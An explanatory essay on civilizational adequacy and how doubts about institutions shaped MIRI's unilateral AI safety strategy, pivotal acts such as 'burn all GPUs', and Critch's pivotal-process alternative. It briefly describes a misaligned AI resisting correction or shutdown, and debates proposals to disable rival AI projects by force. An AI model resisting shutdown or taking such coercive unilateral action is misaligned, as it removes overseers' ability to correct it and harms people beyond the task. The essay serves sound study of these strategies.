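# Civilizational Adequacy and the Choice Between Governance and Unilateral AI Safety Strategies

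## What civilizational adequacy means, and three kinds of AI safety strategy

Civilizational adequacy is the degree to which a society's institutions reliably notice and solve the problems they have the means to solve. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he asked when one person can reasonably expect to solve a problem better than the doctors, academics or central bankers responsible for it. People who worry about AI and expect governments to miss or botch the problem have a motive to look for a plan that does not depend on governments, while those who expect better have a motive to work on laws and treaties.

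### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

Yudkowsky starts from the economic idea that a price is efficient relative to a person if that person cannot predict which way it will move on average. Thousands of well-paid analysts compete to price Microsoft shares, and anyone who finds a mistake can make money by trading on it, which also corrects the price. An amateur who thinks he has spotted an obvious bargain there is almost certainly wrong.

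Houses are different because nobody can short-sell them (borrow one, sell it now and buy it back later for less). If a town has 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who believe that prices can only rise, the price stays too high even if shrewd investors see a fall coming. The price is inefficient because people can predict the fall, and it is what Yudkowsky calls inexploitable because outsiders who predict it have no way to profit.

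Yudkowsky calls a part of society adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has already taken every obvious opportunity to save that many lives for that sum. The definition requires something spent, something gained and a rate of exchange between them, so it makes little sense to ask whether a civilization is adequate without naming a task. For example, the same society can price shares very well and treat winter depression badly.

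The book's best-known example is Japanese monetary policy. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky recalls reading economists' blogs and becoming convinced that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in growth. When a friend asked how an amateur could claim to know this, he pointed to incentives. One committee controls the Japanese money supply, and its members get no bonus when the economy does well. Investors who see the error cannot profit from it, because share prices already reflect the bad policy, and their trades do not change the committee's mind. Share prices could therefore be efficient while the policy stayed wrong for years.

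Yudkowsky took what happened next as confirmation. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply, and Yudkowsky reported real growth of 2.3% after a trend of falling output. Matthew Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) corrects this. Official figures show that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett could find no significant change in the trend afterwards. He agreed that the Bank should have created more money earlier, but his correction removes the evidence that its error was huge and plainly visible. The argument about incentives remains, but it only explains how an error could last, since a committee that gains nothing by being right may still be right.

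### Why institutions get stuck

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups and illustrates all three with one medical case. Some babies cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. For decades the fat in their feed came from soybean oil, and many of them developed severe liver disease. Doctors have treated the disease with fish oil since 2004 (Chang, Puder and Gura, *The Use of Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion*, 2012). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve a fish-oil product, Omegaven, until July 27, 2018, by which time one Texas hospital had treated nearly 300 babies with it (Texas Medical Center, *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies*, 2018).

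Yudkowsky thinks it took fourteen years partly because the people who decide do not bear the consequences. A large trial would have helped to settle the matter, but journals and universities reward researchers for making discoveries and give them little credit for confirming someone else's. The babies would have gained from the trial, but the people who could have run it or paid for it would have gained very little.

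Other decision-makers cannot learn what they need to know. Parents, doctors and politicians hear many alarms about many treatments, and someone whose alarm is true has no good way to prove it, just as the honest seller of a used car cannot easily prove that the car is sound. Yudkowsky adds that hardly any hospitals publish patient outcomes, so patients cannot seek out the better ones.

The cause he stresses most is a system with faults in several places at once. In his toy model, a research project needs both a researcher and a funder. Suppose researchers chase citations while funders want to help patients. A single researcher willing to give up some citations can then take on the best neglected project and get it funded. If funders instead chase prestige, the altruistic researcher finds no money, and an altruistic funder who turns up later finds no researcher. Everyone is making their best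 move given what everyone else is doing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, so the outcome can stay bad for decades even if nobody involved is wicked or stupid.

The medical evidence is messier than the book implied. *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease* (Abi-Aad, Lovell and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 44 patients who switched to fish oil recovered normal bile flow six times faster than 49 earlier patients who had stayed on soybean oil, and fewer of them died. It also gives a key role to plant sterols, compounds in soybean oil, whereas Yudkowsky blamed the balance of fatty acids. *Fish oil-based lipid emulsion in the treatment of parenteral nutrition-associated cholestasis* (Costa, Iannotta and colleagues, 2018) found no difference in recovery speed among very premature infants. The 26 who switched took 45 days on average to recover,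 and the 30 who did not took 43. FDA staff, writing in AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018), judged that the two studies they reviewed were too weak to show that fish oil was better than soybean oil, or even as good. The FDA approved it as a source of calories and fatty acids.

So Yudkowsky was too confident in the treatment. His criticism of the research system holds up better, because after the treatment had been in use for fourteen years, the regulator still had no trial that could settle the question.

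Yudkowsky stresses that seeing an institution fail is far from being able to fix it. When his wife's winter depression did not respond to the standard light box, he hung about 130 bright bulbs around their apartment, and the depression mostly lifted. He did not expect to change psychiatry or become famous. In a later chapter, *Living in an inadequate world*, he warns about people who notice that something is broken, plunge in without checking whether an outsider can win, and fail. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, a podcast conversation that MIRI released, he said that this kind of thinking "does not enable you to save civilization". That is in tension with any plan for one team to save civilization. Deriving such a plan from the book requires a further premise, that advanced AI would give its builders enough power to bypass the stuck institutions without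 repairing them.

### Why advanced AI might be dangerous

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers with good intentions could still fail at it. In his conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky says the difficulty is getting a system to adopt a particular goal, keep it, and act on it in the real world. A system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to resist correction, because it could not achieve most goals if it were switched off.

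In a weak system this is a nuisance that engineers can repair. The worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Yudkowsky compares humans in an economy run by such systems to chimpanzees in ours. His critics often disagree with him about how quickly AI would reach that level. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AI would gain general ability slowly, since it would have to reproduce work that took a whole civilization, and that a slow rise would leave time to notice mistakes. Yudkowsky replies with the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in less than a day and surpassed everything human players had worked out over centuries. Go is a closed game with fixed rules, so the example does not settle much about the wider world. The speed matters here because it determines how long institutions would have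 to react.

Concern about loss of control now reaches well beyond MIRI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), includes it among the risks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report finds that this risk persists while systems get better at working autonomously. Tests before release do not always predict how a system will behave in use, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

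Competition makes things worse. When one developer trims its safety work to get ahead, it sees itself as adding only a little risk, but its rivals then trim theirs to keep up. In a hypothetical case where five developers each have an independent 10% chance of building a system that nobody can control, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. If each does a little less safety work and its chance rises to 15%, the combined chance rises to about 56%. Each company gets the full benefit of moving faster, but everyone shares the danger, and no company can slow down alone without letting a rival take the lead. Yudkowsky would expect institutions to do badly under these conditions.

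He thinks the main problem, though, is that nobody knows how to align a very capable system, however slowly it is built. If he is right, stopping the race only gives people more time to solve alignment, and winning the race achieves nothing unless the winner has solved it.

The acute risk period is the time during which any of several developers could cause a catastrophe by building unsafe advanced AI. MIRI used the phrase in its *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), where it reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. People would need a stable period to work out what such a future looks like, because irreversible decisions made under time pressure tend to go wrong. They could not have that stability while a catastrophe remained possible at any moment, so the acute risk period has to end first. Building one safe system does not end it, since a different developer may build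 an unsafe one the following month. MIRI thought the period would most likely end with one unusually careful project using AI for a few specific engineering tasks. Yudkowsky calls a sufficient standard of care operational adequacy, and a pivotal act is a single action that ends the period. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explained that MIRI's scenario was a guess about how things might go well and that MIRI was not itself trying to build such an AI.

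### Acting alone, binding everyone, or building the institutions

A unilateral strategy is a plan for one team, company or state to make AI safe without the agreement of the rest of the world. It is meant to work even when institutions are stuck, because it doesn't depend on them.

A governance strategy relies on laws, regulators, standards or treaties that bind many developers. It is attractive because developers are in a race, and if all of them have to slow down at once, none loses its place. It also needs the most from institutions, which have to agree on rules, detect cheating and punish it. Little of this exists so far. Many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, but only a few jurisdictions have begun to formally require risk management, according to CADE.

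Institution-building means creating or improving the public bodies that would make, inform and enforce such rules. Its products include the International AI Safety Report and Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose shared priorities include methods for assessing the risk of losing control. Work like this helps officials who cannot otherwise learn what they need to know, but it does not directly change a company's incentive to hurry. Yudkowsky's objection, as he told Harris, is that advanced AI would probably arrive before humanity became much better at fixing its institutions.

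In practice the strategies overlap. A company can try to build the most careful system first and lobby for regulation in the same week.

Adequacy always concerns a particular task, so a person can consistently judge companies, governments and treaties differently. In *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands*, Yudkowsky (2023) doubted that our civilization would get to alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because he thought its academic bureaucracy could not tell whether alignment work is "real or bogus". Someone could accept that judgment about one difficult technical task and still think that governments are able to ban something and punish violators. Another person might trust one government to act but expect a treaty between rival governments to fail. A third might distrust companies most, and so want rules even from mediocre regulators.

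A low estimate of adequacy counts against both governance and unilateral plans, so the choice between them depends on which it weakens more. A unilateral plan needs fewer institutions and so has fewer ways to go wrong. But the careful team carrying it out hires from the same universities and takes money from the same investors as everyone else, and if nobody can tell real alignment work from bogus work, the team may not be able to either. In each of the eight relevant cases, from MIRI's early hopes for a single careful project to the treaty proposals of 2025 and 2026, it matters which institutions people doubted and for which task.

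## MIRI's plan for one careful team to build safe AI first

On October 27, 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, met with three friendly skeptics to discuss whether MIRI had a good strategy. The skeptics were Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoc in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is an edited transcript of the meeting. Karnofsky began by admitting that he often thought MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what it was. Yudkowsky replied that "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own". He did not expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it".

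By "Friendliness" he meant alignment. He went from a low opinion of institutions to a unilateral strategy in two sentences, and the others spent much of the meeting discussing the steps he had skipped.

For example, they asked whether a developer could add safety late. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could go to an AI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and hand over results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with great care from the start, because a powerful AI may rewrite its own code, and one error in the part that governs the rewriting could permanently change its goals. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later a developer can add it, whereas a design that is safe from the ground up needs less technical work but far more persuasion. Amodei asked about a vision system that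 Google might sell, whose inner workings nobody could follow. Yudkowsky said he could accept one inside a safe AI if its learning method was well understood and it supplied information without choosing actions.

Much of the strategy depends on whether safety can come late. If it can, a small group can do its research and then persuade whoever is ahead. If it has to come first, a careful project must exist years before most people are alarmed. Yudkowsky said that the project did not have to be "in MIRI's basement", but that it would need a level of concern far beyond anything he saw in the field.

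Muehlhauser had reached the same strategy, though doubt about civilization, Yudkowsky's main reason for it, was only one of his. He too thought that nobody else would make technical progress, but he also expected to learn about strategy by trying to solve the technical problems, and he had found that such problems attracted stronger researchers and more interest from universities.

### Would anyone else take up the problem?

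Karnofsky thought the problem was much too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and that it had to become a field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant academics. Yudkowsky said he would like this better if he could picture how everyone might learn to build a safe AI without anyone having learned, five years earlier, to build an unsafe one. He estimated that only about 10% of the work concerned the AI's goals, and the other 90% was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. A field that published its progress would therefore give its least careful members most of the instructions for building AI. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with a government taking control of it.

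The others suspected that Yudkowsky's view of civilization depended on a belief that he had rare abilities. He denied this, saying that if he learned the next day that the US National Security Agency had been running a large Friendly AI project, well ahead of MIRI, he would conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on the problem. He did not claim to have a settled theory of why nobody was, because "observation is much more solid than the hypotheses to explain it".

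That is more modest than the account of stuck institutions he published four years later, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. The fact that nobody was working on a problem in 2013 is weak evidence about whether anyone will be in 2033, unless one also knows what is stopping them. Karnofsky similarly said that new fields often attract foolish ideas until they gain some standing, after which the ideas improve. He thought academics mainly lacked the habit of choosing problems by importance, and that they would do good work on this one if someone could interest them in it for any reason. Amodei suggested that everyone might take the danger seriously once AI looked imminent.

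They disagreed most sharply about governments. Yudkowsky recalled the physicist Leo Szilárd, whose campaign over nuclear chain reactions led to Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, and doubted that a president would act on such a letter now. Amodei countered that the geneticist George Church had in effect got $100 million from President Obama that way. He added that NASA takes asteroids seriously at odds of roughly one in ten million a year, and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology over safety concerns. Yudkowsky ranked dangers by how easily officials could grasp them, from asteroids through global warming, engineered viruses and nanotechnology to misaligned AI, and thought officials stopped understanding the danger somewhere between the viruses and the nanotechnology. In the summary that MIRI published with everyone's approval, Karnofsky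 and Amodei hold that it is relatively easy to get people to rally usefully behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky holds that it is hard.

Amodei's examples show officials attending to strange and unlikely risks, but none required a government to stop a profitable industry, which is the case that matters for AI.

### From Friendly AI to a minimal system

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on the premise that creating Friendly AI might be an especially efficient way to do good. Muehlhauser's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI itself, "or at least, a functional equivalent", as the builder. Muehlhauser was less sure, and when the two revised MIRI's bylaws in early 2013, they compromised on a mission of doing research, raising awareness, advising others and, "as necessary", building a smarter-than-human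 intelligence "with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary, and noted that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of being first. But he shared the worry about institutions, fearing that the world's elites would not find the problem fashionable until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be very hard to develop the mathematics in time.

The organization had already changed its spending to match. After planning with more than twenty outside advisers, MIRI (2013) decided to put less effort into public outreach and to focus its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had also handed its annual conference and rationality training to other organizations. Cutting outreach makes sense if the public and its leaders will react too late whatever anyone tells them. Otherwise, it removes something that might have made them react sooner.

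*Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), by Wei Dai, quotes an explanation of why a small team should do better than a company or a government. It comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who had thought about the question with MIRI. Shulman said that a main purpose of a small team is to be able to stop and abandon a design it cannot show to be safe, which Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire". Stopping is much harder for a company with investors and rivals.

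Dai, a computer scientist and a persistent critic of MIRI's plan, doubted that the team would know when to stop. Any design for a Friendly AI would contain answers to philosophical questions, such as what people would want if they thought for longer, and philosophers have hardly ever settled such questions. He did not mind if Yudkowsky tried and failed, but he feared that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong and believe they were right. Yudkowsky replied that the philosophers who could not agree seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures", so their record was little evidence about his own prospects. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed with both men because he thought developers could probably build AI that left humans in control without first settling the philosophy. Dai's worry applies well beyond philosophy, since a team willing to abandon a bad design must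 also be able to recognize one.

MIRI first aimed to build an AI that would act for humanity on a grand scale, guided by what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It later chose a more limited goal, a system that would do a limited amount of science and engineering and accept correction. People could work out the larger questions afterwards, once the world was out of danger. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), one commenter recalls that MIRI made this switch deliberately in about 2016, but isn't very confident of the date.

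Shorter forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the full range of human mental abilities, also affected MIRI's plans. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that MIRI's senior staff had come to think AGI was probably nearer than they had believed. That would leave less time for institutions and MIRI's mathematics to improve.

The strategy that MIRI (2017) published that December called for a "minimal aligned AGI" to end the acute risk period. The system would have only the abilities needed for that job, because each additional ability makes alignment harder. Some readers took "minimal" as permission to do only the minimum safety work. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrected this misreading, explaining that developers should both limit the system's abilities and over-engineer it for safety, so that it fails safely if it turns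 out smarter than they intended.

MIRI thought this outcome would require a project with a large enough technical lead to spend substantial time on safety. It first called such a project "strategically adequate" and later changed the phrase to "operationally adequate". The developers would also need to be able to explain what every part of the system was working on, much as designers of secure software can explain why it has no hidden weaknesses. Most ways of building AI would not allow this without years of extra work, so somebody had to steer the field toward the ways that would, and MIRI's own research was meant to help with this. MIRI believed no existing project met all the conditions. In a footnote, it said that other, less likely paths to a good outcome also deserved some of the world's effort, so its plan did not rule out working with governments.

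### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky explained why the careful project would have to carry out a pivotal act, both in a September 2021 group chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* and in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*.

A project that builds AGI first and is careful enough not to run it at dangerous strength will not keep its lead for long. Yudkowsky guessed that Google's DeepMind would get there first and that somebody else would follow within about a year, or sooner if a state stole the code. The second developer might be careful too, but Yudkowsky expected that by about two years on the technology would be reaching Facebook's AI lab, hobbyists and rival intelligence agencies, any one of which could run it at dangerous strength. The first project's restraint would then have delayed the danger by perhaps two years.

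So while few or no others have AGI, the first project has to use its system for a task big enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. A system that can do this is powerful enough to kill everyone if it goes wrong, so its alignment has to work on the first attempt that carries this risk. If it does, the acute risk period is over, and humanity can take its time over the remaining problems.

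The usual example is destroying the world's AI chips, which Yudkowsky calls "burn all GPUs" after the graphics processors used to train AI. The system would design microscopic machines, and its operators would release them to find and destroy the chips. Nobody could then train a rival system until the industry had rebuilt itself. *AGI Ruin* does not recommend this, because machines hunting for chips all over the world would have to cope with a very complicated environment, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. Yudkowsky used the example to indicate roughly how much power a real pivotal act would need, and said that all the real candidates were politically unacceptable. Dai writes that Yudkowsky actually had a different act in mind, which he kept secret.

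Proponents rejected gentler plans because they thought a system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop a determined developer on another continent. If some modest action could stop everyone, they argued, people could probably take it already, without waiting for AGI. *AGI Ruin* concludes that nobody has named a weak pivotal act because none exists. A participant in the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* remembers suggesting at MIRI that a project could use AI to make billions of dollars, and being told that it had to be "much bigger than that to fix the game board". MIRI's people talked instead about AI that could develop nanotechnology or copy human minds into computers.

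In the 2021 chat, someone asked whether the outlook was grim for technical or social reasons. Yudkowsky said the reasons were technical, because a handful of cooperating projects could not stop the next builder, and neither could a handful of major governments unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The questioner objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination by all of humanity. Yudkowsky answered that, relative to any remotely plausible level of cooperation, "we have a technical problem".

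The exchange shows how much of the argument depends on a low estimate of civilizational adequacy. If governments could detect and stop dangerous projects anywhere, the first developer would not need to do so with an AI. The claim that nothing smaller will do depends on the same premise. A treaty is a smaller technical undertaking than a swarm of machines, and it counts as impossible only if governments cannot agree on one and enforce it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, describes an international ban on AI as a pivotal act. MIRI is now working toward such a ban.

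In the chat, Yudkowsky said that a public campaign of fear might gain three months, or two years, but would lose a great deal of goodwill and might end with officials deciding that they must have AGI first so that the right side would win. Another participant pointed out that public hostility had slowed the genetic modification of humans by much more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that this hostility was indiscriminate and had driven the science into other countries. In a preface, he granted that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, and said that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about what happens once the technology has spread beyond them. Critics have strongly questioned whether anyone would have the right to carry out a pivotal act, and whether planning one makes races worse.

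### Six dimensions of operational adequacy

In November 2017, Yudkowsky wrote a document answering an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI held it back for more than four years, until Yudkowsky (2022) published it almost unedited as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He graded six qualities on a scale from "token" through "improving" and "adequate" to "excellent". He had no overall scorecard for particular companies, but he commented on several.

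| Dimension | What counted as adequate | Remarks on projects in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone up to the board understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the system | Google's Larry Page expected AGI to be friendly automatically; Elon Musk, then on OpenAI's board, had apparently wanted to give superhuman AI away as open source |
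| Closure (keeping research secret) | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and information goes only to those who need it | DeepMind needed more of it; OpenAI had started a fashion for openness |
| Operational security | Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort | DeepMind still had to reach this level |
| Commitment to the common good | An explicit long-run goal like coherent extrapolated volition, and real restraint in the short run | DeepMind and OpenAI both had a significant distance to go, on a dimension that is relatively easy to improve |
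| Alignment mindset | A technical leader who can invent deep safety measures, with almost unlimited authority to apply them | Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI was near the required level |
| Resources | A lead of two years over everyone else | DeepMind was the obvious candidate |

Yudkowsky concluded that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had "literally zero projects they can join". He placed OpenAI behind DeepMind on several dimensions. He thought OpenAI's safety research was better but still did not apply to serious AGI. He guessed it "might be possible to save the Earth" if DeepMind set up a secret internal group with good security, trustworthy leaders and, somehow, the right mindset.

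The strict secrecy standards follow from the pivotal act. Yudkowsky expected that, for at least a year, the project would have an AGI that it could not yet align even for one minimal task, but that anyone could make lethal by removing its safeguards. A leak during that period would probably be fatal. A leak of the main ideas would be nearly as bad, because a careless group might then build a dangerous system with a tenth of the labor. Merging projects would not help much, since the combined project would be only as secure as the weaker partner.

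Yudkowsky called the alignment mindset "the real killer". People with ordinary caution often cannot tell deep caution from a good imitation of it, so a rich founder or a government that tries to hire the right person will probably hire the wrong one and never find out. He concluded that any new project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, although he did not rule out a project under Christiano. A critic who doubts Yudkowsky's judgment has no way to test it, and by his own account the people who fund and regulate AI would not have one either.

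In the document, Yudkowsky was wary of state involvement. Adequate security would have to keep states out. He rated military-grade protection as excellent, but could hardly see how a project might seek it without losing trustworthy leaders. He gave a separate grade, "Unrealistic", to a single global project with an enormous lead and ten or more extra years for alignment work. He thought people should not even try to create one, because the likely result was another reckless competitor, or an AGI controlled by politicians he trusted even less.

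The plan therefore needed one adequate project inside an inadequate world, and it was hard to keep the world's problems out of the project. Suppose, for illustration, that a project had an even chance of being adequate on each of the six dimensions and that the chances were independent. It would be adequate on all six about one time in 64. The real chances are surely linked, since a project with wise leaders is more likely to take security seriously, but they may also be much lower than a half. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky described how ordinary incentives work against closure. AI researchers earn status and higher salaries by publishing, and each publication brings AGI closer. He said that if 150 people at a company know a secret, it will get out over a beer. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep discoveries secret without losing promotions, and said that nobody seemed able to run a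 sizeable closed project full of trustworthy people. Others in the chat were more hopeful, and thought that five trustworthy people and enough computing power were within reach.

A few people can sometimes escape the incentives that trap a whole profession, as Yudkowsky did when he treated his wife's seasonal depression with light bulbs. But a secret project with a two-year lead over DeepMind would be much larger than a household.

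### Did MIRI mean to build it?

Dai's 2025 post described MIRI's plan of about 2013 as building a Friendly AI that would change the world. The post originally said "take over the world", but Dai changed the wording after an argument with Habryka and another commenter. Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for around a decade, recalled that the plan was nearly always to make technical progress on alignment, help create a public field of people working on it, and make key decision-makers saner. He said he understood much less about the four or five years when MIRI kept most of its research confidential. He also saw a very large moral difference between planning to seize power oneself and advising whoever builds AGI anyway, preferably someone legitimate, on how to use it to end the danger.

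The documents support each man's account for a different period. A commenter in the same thread cites a video, online by 2011, in which Yudkowsky says his job is to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one, and the 2013 bylaws leave that possibility open. By 2017 MIRI denied any such intention, and its budget fits the denial. It spent roughly $1.9 million that year and hoped to hire about ten research staff over the next two years, whereas its own standard called for a project able to outrun DeepMind. Dai replied that intentions differed within MIRI, and that Yudkowsky was both the most influential person there and the most eager to take part in building a world-changing AI.

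Who builds the AI matters less for the link between beliefs and strategy than it did to Dai and Habryka. Both versions of the plan rely on one exceptional project because their proponents don't expect the rest of the world to stop other projects.

MIRI gave up on its own contribution before anyone could test the plan. In December 2020, in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares reported limited progress on the research directions that MIRI had begun in 2017 and had been most excited about. This research sought new foundations for AI that people could understand and align from the start, in place of the methods behind today's systems. Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Most of the work was confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how close it came to succeeding.

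Habryka credits MIRI with trying, seeing that its approach would not work, and stopping, as Shulman had said a small team could. Stopping was easier for MIRI than it would be for a company with a nearly finished product, because MIRI had no dangerous system to abandon.

In 2022, in comments under the six dimensions, MIRI's Rob Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no new research direction promising enough to focus on, though some MIRI researchers were continuing the older ones. MIRI was publishing its private thinking because it had become less confident about the best path. Bensinger now hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of different approaches, so that the field could move to whichever worked best. Karnofsky had urged something similar in 2013.

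## The dispute over pivotal acts

By 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at MIRI, had heard the case for pivotal acts from dozens of people. Some were joking, but at least a dozen seriously told him that the first company to build safe AGI should shut down all the others by force, because otherwise nobody would. He replied in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He used "force" to mean any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples included hacking rivals' computers, sending out tiny robots to destroy their hardware, and using AI to flood the media with campaigns against them. He was relieved that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to think this way.

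### The cost of merely intending it

Critch's first argument concerns the years when a company has the plan but does not yet have the AGI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A company that plans to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who will accept a very hostile stance toward the rest of the world.
2. Such people distrust other organizations, which then stop wanting to work with them. As the company grows, they also start to distrust new colleagues who might turn against the plan.
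3. Staff leave and talk, so rivals find out. The rivals fear losing any say over the future, and they fear for their own safety if an attack on their hardware goes wrong.
4. Frightened rivals hurry and take more risks. The company itself, once it has a powerful system, feels pressure to use it before someone stops it.
5. So the intention makes a catastrophe likelier even if nobody ever carries out the act.

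One commenter doubted the fourth step, arguing that developers already have more than enough reasons to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers some support for the step. A developer who expects the winner to gain a large advantage has little to gain by waiting. The size of a possible disaster doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second, because a disaster would hurt the developer just as much if a rival caused it. If a rival is known to be planning to shut everyone else down, going second looks even worse, so the race should speed up. It is hard to say by how much, and the effect would be small if developers are already moving nearly as fast as they can.

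John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, granted that the intention causes problems but thought Critch had asked the wrong question. Wentworth wanted to know whether aiming for a unilateral act reduces the chance of extinction more than aiming for a joint one. He believed it does, because he thought a unilateral act was easier to carry out by "multiple orders of magnitude", though he gave no calculation for this.

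### A step missing from the usual argument

Critch also thought the usual reasoning for pivotal acts was fallacious. As he reports it, the premises are that AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully, and that if the first group with safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

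Critch accepted both premises, except that he would say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". This change shows that the premises imply only that somebody has to stop the other projects, not that the first group has to do it or has to use its AGI. Critch expected any company to develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

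The argument is valid with the added premise that nobody else will stop the other projects in time. Yudkowsky already believed this, so the charge of fallacy does little to weaken his argument. Wentworth defended the added premise in the comments under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it, despite many proposed rules and frightening demonstrations. He expected AI to be harder to regulate, since everybody understands what a plague is and no giant industry depends on gain-of-function research. About a year later he wrote that he should probably lose some credit for the comment, since the world had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, though he still expected no ban.

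Critch was not much more hopeful about governments than his opponents were. He thought humanity should develop ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, which ruin electronics. He objected only to AGI companies planning to build them. Yudkowsky replied that getting humanity to do this "sounds obviously impossible in real life", and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first. Critch answered that an outside observer might well bet on Yudkowsky's side, but that giving up on mainstream institutions was unproductive.

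Both men thought civilizational adequacy was low, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Someone who gives international cooperation a 10% chance of success should still pursue it if the unilateral plan has a 1% chance, especially if preparing for the unilateral plan makes cooperation harder.

### Pivotal processes

Critch described his alternative in June 2022, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop every dangerous project by itself, and he took this as a reason to stop looking for a single actor. His argument has three premises:

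1. Humanity has to make a large change of direction to become safe, which he calls a pivotal outcome.
2. Any one actor able to impose that change would be dangerous, and its preparations would alarm everyone else.
3. Several states and companies could each carry out a part of the change, a piece at a time, without setting off those alarms and without hiring people who are willing to invade other people's property.

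He concluded that humanity should aim for a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about the outcome together. He granted that this involves solving many coordination problems, and he did not predict that humanity would solve them.

His example was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that would disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some states designed the emitters and others installed them on their own territory.

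Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such things are scary, and that vagueness can make a proposal sound less scary. Other commenters argued that a pulse emitter is probably a kind of warhead, so a system in the United States that detected a rogue AI in China would be firing on China, possibly by mistake. Another objection was that any program complex enough to recognize a rogue AI would probably also be complex enough for a rogue AI to hack.

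Critch had asked readers to accept the example and consider only how the change came about, so these criticisms do not refute him. They do show that much of the coercion remains when the work is spread over many institutions. The coercion would then come from states, which are accountable to others in a way that an AI company's secret project is not.

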